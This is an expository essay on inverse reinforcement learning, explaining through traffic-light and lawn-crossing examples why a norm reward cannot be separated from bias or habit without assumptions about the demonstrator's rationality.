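# Why norm rewards cannot be inferred without assumptions about demonstrator rationality

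## Task rewards, norm rewards and learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Engineers use it when they can show a machine good behaviour but cannot write the goal down as a formula. Some researchers want to learn social norms in a similar way. Norms are the mostly unwritten rules about what people may, must or must not do in a given place, and a machine that works among people needs to know them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot in a home where nobody has written down where to walk without disrupting residents, when someone may change the television channel, or how people line up for snacks. The robot has to learn these norms from what people do and how they react.

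Behaviour, though, has causes other than norms. A nurse who takes the long way round the common room may be respecting a norm, but may also be fetching something, acting on a false belief that the short way is blocked, or following a habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how well the agent pursues it. Inferring a norm from behaviour therefore requires assumptions beyond the behaviour itself.

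### From reward to policy and back

A driver going home at three in the morning waits at a red light, even though the crossroads is empty and the view is clear in every direction.

A *state* describes the parts of the situation that matter to the choice, such as where the car is, what colour the light is and whether anything is coming. An *action* is something the driver can do in that state, in this case wait or go. A *policy*, written π, assigns an action to every state, including states the driver has not yet met, so it covers much more than a log of one trip. A *reward*, written R, assigns a number to each action in each state according to how good or bad the driver considers that action there. It represents what the driver values and does not mean payment or pleasure.

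In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the reward R, and an algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most of it over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system called the *learner* observes a person or agent, the *demonstrator*, and looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's policy. The alternative, behaviour cloning, skips the reward and trains a model to output whatever the demonstrator did in each state.

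The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts behavioral cloning with reward inference, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. A robot that clones the expert learns to turn right at a particular intersection, and can fail at intersections the expert never visited. A robot that infers the reward may learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can then plan a route through streets the expert never used.

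Inferring a reward from a policy is ambiguous even when the demonstrator never errs, because many rewards fit the same policy. Doubling every number in R leaves the best policy unchanged, and setting every number to zero makes all policies equally good, including the observed one. More varied observation can remove some of this ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites results showing that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics (the rules by which actions change the world, such as how a car responds on ice and on dry road) can resolve the ambiguity that a single environment leaves. But the paper's own analysis assumes the expert is competent enough to act optimally for the true reward, apart from a known amount of randomness.

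### Splitting the reward

To talk about norms, write the demonstrator's reward as a sum:

R = T + N

The *task reward* T comes from the task itself, which for the driver is arriving quickly and safely. The *norm reward* N comes from respecting a norm, whatever the task is.

Suppose waiting out the light gives the driver a task reward T of −1, for lost time, and going gives 0, since the road is empty. On the task reward alone, the driver should go. If the norm reward N assigns −5 to crossing on red, T + N is −1 for waiting and −5 for going, so a driver who chooses the better option waits.

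Economists used this form before machine learning adopted it. In a model by Krupka and Weber, described in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a person's utility combines the value of the money an action brings with the action's social appropriateness, weighted by how much that person cares about being appropriate. Levitt and List similarly combined a money payoff with a moral cost or benefit. According to *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021), Krupka and Weber measured their norm term by asking participants to rate how appropriate each available action was, rather than inferring the ratings from people's choices.

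*NormGym* uses the same split in a simulated world. The newcomer's reward is its task reward minus a penalty for each time the community sanctions it. A *sanction* is an observable penalty, rebuke or correction that follows conduct.

A designer has two reasons to want N by itself.

One is that N should outlive the task. Tomorrow the machine that learned from our driver may be delivering parcels, and the driver's wish to get home is then useless to it, while the rule about red lights still applies. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, make this argument about household robots. Throwing out garbage and mopping floors each get a simple reward of their own, and a shared reward covers how to behave meanwhile: move safely, take care with delicate objects, close the cupboard doors. (Their shared part is broader than a norm reward,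 since it also includes saving electricity.)

Learning a shared reward that carries over to new tasks is harder than writing down the sum. Glazer and colleagues gave simulated robot arms a simple shared reward for moving at a set speed. New agents trained with rewards learned on one kind of task reached 82% to 93% of that speed on the same kind of task, but only 20% to 50% on four other kinds. The learned rewards evidently included features of the task as well as the shared behaviour, and the remedy was to train on many different tasks at once. The researchers also had to give the learner the task reward. Without it, even perfect knowledge of R would not determine N, because moving an amount from T to N leaves the sum unchanged.

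The other reason is that a learner that copies the whole policy also copies its mistakes. Suppose our driver also detours round a bridge that reopened last year. A clone would keep taking the detour forever. Armstrong and Mindermann write that the usual reasons for learning a reward instead of imitating a policy include outperforming the human, interpretability and transfer to new environments. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses transfer, with drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track and a learned policy that has to work on city streets. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a worked example of how a policy moved from one environment to another can produce meaningless behaviour.

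Treating reward as the sum of a task reward and a norm reward is an idealisation that doesn't account well for personal taste. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, describe a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees someone carry a tray to the far end of the room. The person may be following a norm or may just like returning trays. Either could persist when the task changes, so persistence alone doesn't identify a norm. Tan and Ong distinguish the two by treating norms as shared across the people in a setting and desires as specific to individuals. However, their participants judged that a diner's desire to return the tray depends on whether the norm exists, which suggests that, at least in the lay view, people come to want what the norm requires.

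### The planner

A reward does not drive a car. Something has to turn what the driver values into what the driver does, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it the *planner*. Formally the planner p is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner p represents all of the demonstrator's rationality and irrationality. A perfect planner returns the best policy for any reward it is given. A planner that models a human has to reflect that people forget things, look only a few steps ahead and act on false beliefs. A planner and a reward form a *compatible pair* if together they produce exactly the observed policy.

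The learner sees, at best, the demonstrator's policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it knows the policy and the environment completely, so it can already predict everything the demonstrator will do and would gain nothing from more observation. It still has to infer two unknowns, the planner p and the reward R, from one observed quantity.

Now each explanation of the wait at the red light has somewhere to go.

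A *norm* is a standard of permitted or required conduct that the demonstrator respects for its own sake or because others expect and enforce it. It is part of N.

A *bias* is a systematic error in how the demonstrator judges or plans that leads away from what the demonstrator values. It is part of the planner. The word "systematic" excludes random errors, which tend to average out over many observations. A bias shifts behavior in the same direction every time, so to an observer it can look just like a preference.

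A *habit* is an action that a familiar situation triggers and that persists, at least for a time, after its results lose their value. Habits are also part of the planner. Psychologists contrast them with goal-directed actions, which typically change when the value of the outcome changes. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, describe how actions repeated in stable contexts can become habits and stop adjusting in this way. *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* (2026) gives the example of someone who keeps eating biscuits after they have gone stale.

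| Reading of the wait | Planner | Norm reward N |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Weighs the options correctly | −5 for crossing on red |
| Bias | Plans as if crossing carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash that costs 5,000 | 0 |
| Habit | Brakes at red lights without weighing anything | 0 |

In the biased case, the imagined crash adds an expected penalty of 5 to going, compared with 1 for waiting, so the driver waits. The habitual driver waits without comparing the two. An observer could not tell the three drivers apart, but the difference matters to whoever builds a machine that learns from them. A delivery van should also wait at red lights if the driver is respecting a norm, but if the driver only overestimates the risk of a crash on an empty road, the van would be copying an error that the driver would want to correct.

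The table's categories are less distinct in people. *Bad habits–good goals?*, a meta-analysis of habit research, places responses on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control, and notes that experimenters find habits difficult to induce in human laboratory tasks. A driver can also begin by braking out of respect for the rule and, twenty years later, brake without thinking. A modeller could even remove the habit from p and add a small reward for sticking to routine to R without changing the resulting behaviour. Putting habits in the planner is therefore a decision about what a machine should inherit, and it keeps the machine from learning a mere routine as a value.

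### Norms and regularities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) rejects defining a norm as whatever most people in a place do, giving the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Nearly everyone does it, but they would do it whether or not they expected others to. A norm can also exist where few people are seen following it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer would have counted few acts of sharing, even though the hunters went off alone because of the sharing norm.

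Unlike a social norm, a regularity need not depend on other people's expectations. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, described in the same entry, people prefer to conform to a social norm on condition that they believe enough others conform and enough others expect them to. Some regularities that do depend on expectations still belong in T. Where everyone drives on the right, safety gives a driver enough reason to do the same, even without a norm. Philosophers call this a convention. Following a convention serves the individual's immediate interest, which following a social norm almost never does.

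The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) says that norms typically appear as regularities kept in place by social sanctions and pressure, and Li and colleagues include observable sanctions in their definition. That is sensible for a benchmark, where someone has to be able to mark the answers, but it is too narrow as a general definition, because not all social norms involve sanctions, and people often conform when they are anonymous and almost certain not to be caught. The definition above therefore has two parts, counting both respect for the rule itself and concern for what others will do about a breach towards N.

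Li and colleagues also tested whether a learner can distinguish norms from other regularities in behaviour. They took eight norms that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the background characters an extra, unrelated behaviour that nobody sanctioned. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never named the extra behaviour as the norm. Across all 50 norms, it finished its task without a violation in 44.0% of test episodes, compared with 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of the difficulty was in finding the norm, not obeying it. Claude Opus 5, the best model they tested, reached 55.3% without being told the norm. These models also saw a red X appear on anyone who broke the rule, which gave them much more evidence than conduct alone.

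### A word with two uses

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for a premise about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned from observation, such as what counts as approximately rational or which rewards are more likely than others. This differs from a social norm such as "stop at red lights", which a driver follows or breaks. Whoever interprets the driver's behavior makes the normative assumption, for example that people who keep putting up with a small inconvenience usually have a reason that matters to them. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people rely on shared assumptions of this kind, mostly without noticing, whenever they agree that somebody is acting irrationally.

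An observer who sees a car waiting at an empty crossroads and concludes that the driver is law-abiding has already made an assumption about the driver's rationality. A machine has only the assumptions that someone builds into it. Without such an assumption, the driver's behavior alone gives a learner no grounds for assigning anything to the norm reward N.

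## Why every norm reward fits the same behaviour

A path runs round a lawn from a gate to an office door. Going round takes 6 steps. Cutting across takes 4, and 2 of those are on the grass. Each step adds −1 to the task reward T, so T is −6 for going round and −4 for cutting across. One walker comes through the gate every morning and always goes round.

On the task reward alone the walker should cross. At least four stories explain why that never happens.

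The walker may respect a norm against walking on the grass. The norm reward N attaches a penalty c to crossing. Crossing is then worth −4 − c and going round is still worth −6, so a walker who picks the better route goes round whenever c is greater than 2.

Another possibility is that there is no norm and the walker is biased. Every step, on grass or not, has a real disutility of 1, but when deciding, the walker imagines each grass step as k times as bad as it really is, perhaps because they once got wet socks. Crossing takes 2 ordinary steps and 2 grass steps, so its imagined disutility is 2 + 2k, which is more than 6 whenever k is greater than 2.

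Or the walker may go round the lawn out of habit. A fence once stood along its edge, so everyone had to go round, and the walker kept doing so after the fence was gone. N is again 0, and the planner doesn't compare the routes.

In the last story, the walker would love to cross, so N is +3 for crossing. Crossing is then worth −1 and going round is worth −6, but the planner picks the worse route, so the walker goes round. This sounds absurd, but a shy person who longs to take the short cut and loses their nerve every morning is fairly close to this.

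A delivery robot that inherits T + N from this walker should keep off the grass in the norm story and cross it in the other three. If the robot only had to reproduce the walker's route, the choice of story wouldn't matter. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where an inferred reward has to match the demonstrator's real motives if the goal is to find out what somebody wants, but not if the goal is imitation.

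### Any reward, given the right planner

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such a story exists for every candidate reward, meaning any function that gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. (The lawn's numbers fit this range once we divide them all by a large enough constant.) As before, the learner knows the environment and the whole policy. But a planner may be any function from rewards to policies, so the learner cannot assume even that people are roughly sensible.

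Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p gives p(R) = π.

The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward. This includes R, so the theorem holds.

The theorem has a companion statement about planners. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, some reward R gives p(R) = π. This is true by definition, since "p can produce π" means that p returns π for some reward.

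The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call trivial, uses a planner that keeps the walker off the lawn out of habit, whatever the reward. This planner produces the same behaviour under a penalty of 3 for crossing, no penalty, or a reward for digging up the lawn. The observed policy therefore excludes no reward. It excludes only planners that could never have produced it, such as one that crosses every lawn whatever the reward.

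It is tempting to shrug this off, since nobody thinks a person is a lookup table with a reward stapled on. But that conviction didn't come from watching the walker. The lookup table predicts the same steps on the same mornings as the most sensible planner would, so whatever rules it out must be something the learner believed beforehand. (A preference for simple explanations is the obvious candidate, and it has problems of its own.)

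The same problem arises without lookup tables. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose hand is so strong that only one unlikely holding of Bob's can beat it. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds of the cards favour her. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and expect to lose because his confidence suggests that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These motives are exact opposites for this decision, yet calling is sensible under either, given the corresponding belief about who will win.

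A learner that works with probabilities hits the same obstacle. To apply Bayes' rule, it needs to know how probable the observed policy is under each reward:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over planners. Its last factor, P(p), is the probability the learner assigned to each planner before seeing anything, and without it the left-hand side is undefined.

Suppose the learner considers only two norm penalties, c = 4 and c = 0, and three planners for the walker: a sensible one, one with the grass bias at k = 3, and the habit. With c = 4, all three planners go round. With c = 0, the sensible planner crosses, while the other two still go round. If the learner starts out 90% sure that the walker is sensible, seeing the walker go round favours the norm by 10 to 1. If it starts out only 10% sure, the same route favours the norm only slightly, by 10 to 9.

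Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. In their version, behaviour corresponds to what is, and the demonstrator's reward to what ought to be.

### More mornings and more lawns

Observing more mornings would not help either of those learners. Each of the three planners either always goes round or always crosses, so mornings after the first add no information, and the odds stay at 10 to 1 or 10 to 9.

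Watching the walker elsewhere looks more promising. If the walker cuts every corner in the car park, that seems to show that they care about saving steps and that something about the lawn is special.

Watching the same person in a car park helps to identify the reward if the same planner is at work in both places. But adding the car park to the set of states also makes the policy a longer list: cut corners on tarmac, go round on grass. A lookup-table planner that returns this longer list whatever the reward fits as well as before. The same is true if we add rainy days, late mornings and lawns in other towns. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting also covers memory, hidden information and seemingly random conduct, because a modeller can write all of these into the state. Even if we rule out the lookup table, we learn little from the car park about whether the person keeps off the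 grass to avoid wet socks.

Villin and colleagues cite varied dynamics as a remedy, but this requires a nearly optimal expert. Without one, the new demonstrations only add more of the policy to explain. An experimenter who alters the lawn can learn more about the reward than a bystander can, but only by assuming that some part of the planner stays the same when the lawn changes.

Later researchers have accepted the result and looked for ways around it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) says that, because of this result, methods that use only behaviour must make strong assumptions about how rewards produce behaviour. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known and learning the link between behaviour and reward from those tasks.

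### What the ambiguity can cost

*Regret* is the usual measure of how badly a machine does when it acts on a wrongly inferred reward. It is the value that the machine's policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which addresses a different problem, in which a machine receives a reward signal that a fault of unknown form may have altered. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If faults can take any form, the robot cannot tell that the shower reading is wrong. The reading for baking cakes could be the faulty one, and showering could really be that good. Armstrong and Mindermann replace the faulty signal with the demonstrator's policy,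 which they treat as a distorted version of what an ideal agent with the same reward would do.

The bound is

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

Whatever policy π the machine follows, there is some reward under which the regret of π is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward.

The proof works by turning rewards upside down. Pick a reward R and consider −R beside it. A policy that earns V under R earns −V under −R. Its regret under R is the best achievable value minus V. Its regret under −R is V minus the worst achievable value. Add these and V cancels, leaving best minus worst, which is the largest regret possible under R. So whatever the policy, its regret under R or its regret under −R comes to at least half of that. Choosing the R with the widest gap between best and worst gives the bound. (Everitt and colleagues let rewards run from 0 to 1,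 so they use 1 − R where this version has −R.)

Suppose the robot cannot tell whether crossing the lawn is worth +1 and going round it −1, or the reverse. If it always crosses or always goes round, its regret could be 2. If it tosses a coin to decide, its expected regret is 1 under either reward. Without assumptions about the planner, watching the walker cannot guarantee the robot a lower expected regret than tossing a coin.

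In this worst case, the reversed reward can't be ruled out, but that doesn't make it likely. Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, because if every conceivable fault is allowed, what the machine observes need not depend on what is true. For all their positive results, they first limit the possible faults, for example by assuming that the designers have made certain states safe. The equivalent step in learning norms is to limit which planners are considered possible.

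### When the learner knows the task

A designer often knows the task reward. Perhaps that is enough to pin down the norm?

It isn't. What follows in this part is a consequence of Theorem 1 and not a result in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, which does not split the reward into task and norm. Fix T. Then for every norm reward N, some planner p gives

p(T + N) = π

The proof is that T + N is a reward, and Theorem 1 holds for every reward. The entries of T + N must stay between −1 and 1, which we can ensure by changing units. Knowing that each step lowers the reward by exactly 1 therefore doesn't help the learner infer c.

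Knowing T lowers the regret bound slightly. Suppose N for crossing could lie anywhere between −10 and +10. If it is −10, crossing is worth −14 and going round is worth −6, so the robot loses 8 whenever it crosses. If it is +10, crossing is worth 6 and going round is still worth −6, so the robot loses 12 whenever it goes round. A robot that crosses 60% of the time has an average regret of at most 4.8, which is 40% of the maximum of 12 instead of half. As the range for N widens, this share approaches half again. If the designer could assume that no norm about grass outweighs 2 steps, crossing would never be a mistake, but the designer cannot infer that assumption from the walker's behaviour.

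A planner that pays no attention to the reward looks suspicious on paper. Reversing the norm doesn't require anything so crude.

Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R are a compatible pair, so are −p and −R, because the minus signs cancel. For a walker with a norm penalty of 3, the negated pair describes someone who enjoys every step, enjoys trespassing too, and reliably picks the less enjoyable route. A learner that knows the task reward T can rule out this pair, because it negates T as well as the norm penalty.

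Flipping the norm alone takes a slightly different planner:

p′(R) = p(2T − R)

Give it the reward T − N, in which the norm has the opposite sign:

p′(T − N) = p(2T − T + N) = p(T + N) = π

So T − N fits the behaviour exactly as well as T + N. With N = −3 for crossing, T − N makes crossing worth −1 and going round worth −6. This is the case of the shy walker from the beginning. The planner p′ converts −1 into 2 × (−4) + 1 = −7, leaves −6 as it is, and goes round.

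The theorem requires both T + N and T − N to lie between −1 and 1. This holds if we choose units in which |T| + |N| never exceeds 1. In the lawn example, dividing every value by 7 is enough. Where 2T − R falls outside the range, p′ can return anything, such as p(R).

When no norm applies, the reward is just T, and p′ plans exactly as p does, since p′(T) = p(2T − T) = p(T). If the lawn were paved, a walker with planner p′ would take the short way like anyone else. A learner could therefore test this walker on any number of tasks without norms, with T standing for the task at hand, and find no flaw in the walker's planning, yet still not know whether the walker respects the rule about the grass or wants to break it.

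Probably no one has to take p′ seriously as a description of people. It describes someone who is capable at everything except acting on norms, where they do the opposite of what they value. But to dismiss it, the learner needs the premise that people tend to act in line with their norms. Although nearly everyone would accept that premise, it is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and someone has to supply it.

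N remains undetermined even when the task is known and the walker is perfectly rational. The rule might forbid the first patch of grass, the second, or both, and the penalty could be any number above 2. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers methods for inferring what an expert must not do, calls the problem ill-posed for this reason and illustrates it with three different forbidden regions that explain the same demonstrations. The walker behaves the same way under all of these rules, but the difference would matter to a robot whose short cut touches only the first patch.

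### Crossing on three mornings in thirty

In practice, designers restrict the planner. One of the most common choices is *Boltzmann rationality*, a model in which better actions are exponentially more likely. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines the probability of an action as proportional to exp(β × value), where the value counts the reward of the action and of everything that follows if the agent continues optimally. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at large β it hardly ever errs.

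Suppose now that the walker goes round on 27 of 30 mornings and crosses on the other 3. The odds are 9 to 1. Under Boltzmann rationality, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value between the routes, and that difference is −6 − (−4 − c) = c − 2. So

β(c − 2) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

This is one equation with two unknowns.

| Assumed β | Implied norm penalty c |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 4.2 |
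| 0.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 24 |

A careful walker with a modest norm and a careless walker with a strict one can cross equally often. Observing more mornings would give a more accurate figure than 2.2, but wouldn't show how to divide it between β and c.

Under the Boltzmann model, c is above 2 for every positive β, so a learner that accepts the model can at least conclude that a penalty exists. This conclusion depends on the premise that the walker is more likely to choose better options. If β = −1, then c = −0.2, which describes a walker who slightly likes the grass and tends to choose badly. The conclusion can also be wrong if the model omits a bias. With the grass bias k included, the equation becomes β(2k + c − 4) = 2.2, so β = 1 and no norm penalty (c = 0) give k = 3.1. A learner that assumes β = 1 but leaves out the bias will infer a norm penalty of 4.2 for this same walker.

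*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) analyses a closely related problem in two-player zero-sum games. The players follow a similar rule with a temperature τ, which corresponds to 1/β, and their behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. Multiplying both by the same number changes nothing observable, so a highly rational player in a low-stakes game looks just like an erratic player in a high-stakes one. The paper proposes assuming the overall size of the reward. Rewards and temperature can then both be recovered, provided that the players don't choose uniformly at random and that the data contain enough independent comparisons. If the assumed size is wrong, the relative weights of the different parts of the reward are still correct.

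That last result would help with norms, because a designer needs to know c relative to the cost of a step. But the lawn doesn't meet the condition about comparisons, because the learner has to use a single choice between two routes to determine both how much the walker minds steps and how much the walker minds the grass. A second fork with no grass would supply the missing comparison, if the walker is as careful there as at the lawn.

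According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods need the designer to set β, and a wrong value can bias the learned reward or lose part of the signal. In the paper's gridworld tests, the effect of β varied with the number of demonstrations. The paper leaves inferring β together with the reward to future work.

The learner can form its estimate only because the walker crossed on three mornings. If the walker had never crossed, the record would show only that c is greater than 2, because under the Boltzmann model the fit to such a record keeps improving as β(c − 2) grows without limit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives a similar general result. If an observer assumes only that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero as it learns, the observer can infer which action the agent prefers in each state but, in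 general, nothing more about its preferences. Assuming Boltzmann rationality makes it possible to bound the error in the inferred reward. The paper also points out that Boltzmann rationality is a poor model of human limits, since an agent would have to estimate every value perfectly to make mistakes in exactly the proportions the model predicts.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and machine-learning researchers explain choices like the walker's three crossings. Economists treat them as optimal given something the agent could see and the observer could not, such as that the walker was late on those three mornings. Machine-learning researchers treat them as errors, or as randomness that the agent has some reason to keep. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard versions of the economists'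 model and the model with deliberate randomness produce identical choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions can tell them apart. For a norm, the two models differ on whether the walker broke the rule three times or had a good reason for an exception each time.

### When the learner knows the planner

The ordinary ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning remain even when the learner knows the planner, but they are milder.

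The mildest change is rescaling, such as doubling every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it harmless because it preserves the order of preference. It is also harmless for norms, as long as T and N scale by the same factor. For example, a norm penalty of 4 with a step penalty of 1 is equivalent to a norm penalty of 8 with a step penalty of 2.

*Shaping* is a less harmless change to the reward. It uses any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Shaping adds Φ of the current state to the reward for each action and subtracts γ times the expected Φ of the next state. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. Kang shows that shaping doesn't change the demonstrator's policy. Along any route, the Φ added at each step cancels the amount subtracted at the step before, which leaves only Φ of the starting state, and that is the same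 for every route from there. Kang also restates a theorem by Magnac and Thesmar and by Cao and colleagues that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-type policy only if they differ by shaping. So for a known planner of this type, shaping is the only ambiguity left in the reward.

Suppose a second walker has no norm about grass and crosses it on most mornings. With γ = 1 and Φ equal to 3 on the grass and 0 everywhere else, the shaped reward subtracts an extra 3 for stepping onto the grass, adds 3 for stepping off, and doesn't change the reward for moving between patches of grass. The total for crossing is still −4, so this reward fits the second walker perfectly. But a designer who looks only at the reward for stepping onto the grass will see a penalty of 3 and may well call it a norm. If the robot is then given a job that ends on the grass, such as delivering a picnic, the 3 is never added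 back. The robot will be reluctant to walk on lawns, even though it learned from someone who regularly does. Rawat and Rust show more generally that rewards that are equivalent in one environment can lead to different behaviour when the rules of the environment change.

Setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability produces a reward that fits any demonstrator. For the walker who goes round on 27 mornings in 30, the rewards are about −0.1 for going round and −2.3 for crossing. With β = 1, these rewards reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, but they contain no information beyond them.

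Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by fixing in advance the reward of one action in each state, called the *anchor action*. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, the anchor action was replacing the engine, whose cost the modeller could look up. If the discount factor and transition rules are also known, the choice probabilities determine every other reward.

Kang disagrees with Rawat and Rust about this device. Kang calls it a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous, because if the declared value is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly but the rewards are wrong, and predictions for new situations may be too. Both are right about what they describe, but Rawat and Rust's warning matters more for inferring norms. A natural anchor would be an action that no norm governs,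 such as standing still. If standing still is rude in a doorway, the declared value is wrong there and the error spreads to the other rewards. This matters because the only reason to extract N is to use it in new situations.

Knowing the planner also means knowing what the demonstrator believes. For a world with 10 states and 4 actions, Rawat and Rust count 30 free numbers in the policy and 431 in the discount factor, rewards and beliefs behind it. The usual way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct.

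*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an AI system's correct beliefs about its familiar environment may not be enough for an observer to predict what it will do in a new one. The paper assumes that the system acts optimally given its beliefs, that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions where it trained, and that the observer can measure its goal. In the paper's example, the system recommends treatments, and the observer wants to predict what it will recommend to patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease agree on everything anyone has observed but lead to opposite recommendations for these patients, and the observer cannot tell which model the system has.

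Anchors, extra environments and correct beliefs narrow down the reward for a planner that the learner has already chosen. In the lawn example, a learner that assumes β = 1 and anchors the reward for going round at −6 will infer a reward of −8.2 for crossing. This implies a norm penalty of 4.2, the only value consistent with its assumptions. The learner will infer the same penalty even if the walker is just afraid of wet socks.

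## Whether a preference for simple explanations breaks the tie

If someone walks round a lawn every morning, they might love trespassing and pick the worse route each time, but few people would accept such a contrived explanation. Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, seems well suited to ruling out such explanations. It assumes nothing about people, so a learner could adopt it without deciding what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns whether it would be enough.

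### Measuring simplicity

A machine that prefers simple explanations needs a numerical measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of an object. A million nines are simple because a one-line loop prints them, while a million random digits are complex because the program has to contain all of them. K(p, R) denotes the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes both a planner p and a reward R.

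A simplicity prior usually gives a description of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A pair that is 10 bits longer than its rival therefore starts out about 1,000 times less probable. Observations then rule out the incompatible pairs, and the hope is that the shortest remaining pair is the true one.

It is reasonable to hope that a preference for simple explanations breaks the tie. Theorem 1 says that every reward fits the behaviour if the planner is free. It resembles a family of "no free lunch" theorems, and a preference for simplicity generally overcomes the problem they describe. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, but people who draw the straight line mostly do well. Similarly, the walker's policy is a long list covering every lawn, car park and rainy day, and the description "minds extra steps and respects a rule about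 grass" might compress it a good deal.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, enough to describe one language in the other, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Someone could even design a language in which the single symbol 0 encodes the true planner and reward. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann require a *c-reasonable* language, one in which a few basic rearrangements of a planner and a reward never lengthen the description by more than c bits. They leave it to intuition how small c should be. Defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

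### Three cheap explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs directly from the policy π and call them degenerate because none gives any insight into the demonstrator. The names in this table are informal.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | As a claim about norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure habit | Returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | There are no norms |
| A rule for everything | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the demonstrator does, 0 for anything else | A norm requires every single act |
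| Pure defiance | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the demonstrator does, 0 for anything else | Every norm is reversed, and each act breaks one |

A robot given the reward from the pure-habit pair would have no preference about where it walked. With the reward from the rule-for-everything pair, it would treat the walker's whole route as mandatory. With the reward from the pure-defiance pair, it would try to do anything the walker didn't do.

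All three are cheap to describe. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair, true or false. Add an instruction to apply its planner to its reward, which yields π. Then add an instruction to output "a planner that always returns π" together with a reward of zero. The longer program describes the pure-habit pair, and in a c-reasonable language it is at most c bits longer than the one we started with:

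K(pure habit) ≤ K(shortest compatible pair) + c

The "rule for everything" pair needs added instructions to check whether an action matches π and pick the best-scoring action, which takes a short loop in most languages. The "pure defiance" pair needs two more minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state in Proposition 7 that all three pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs, meaning within c bits of the minimum complexity.

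A pair within c bits of the minimum can still be far less probable than the shortest pair under a simplicity prior. If the true pair is the shortest and pure habit takes 20 more bits of instructions, the prior favours the truth by about a million to one. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, raised a related worry about an earlier draft. The constant might be large, and the number of pairs counted among the simplest grows exponentially with it, so being one of them would mean little. Proposition 7 shows that simplicity cannot rule out the degenerate pairs by a wide margin in bits. To show that simplicity selects one of them, one must also show that the true pair is more than slightly longer than the minimum.

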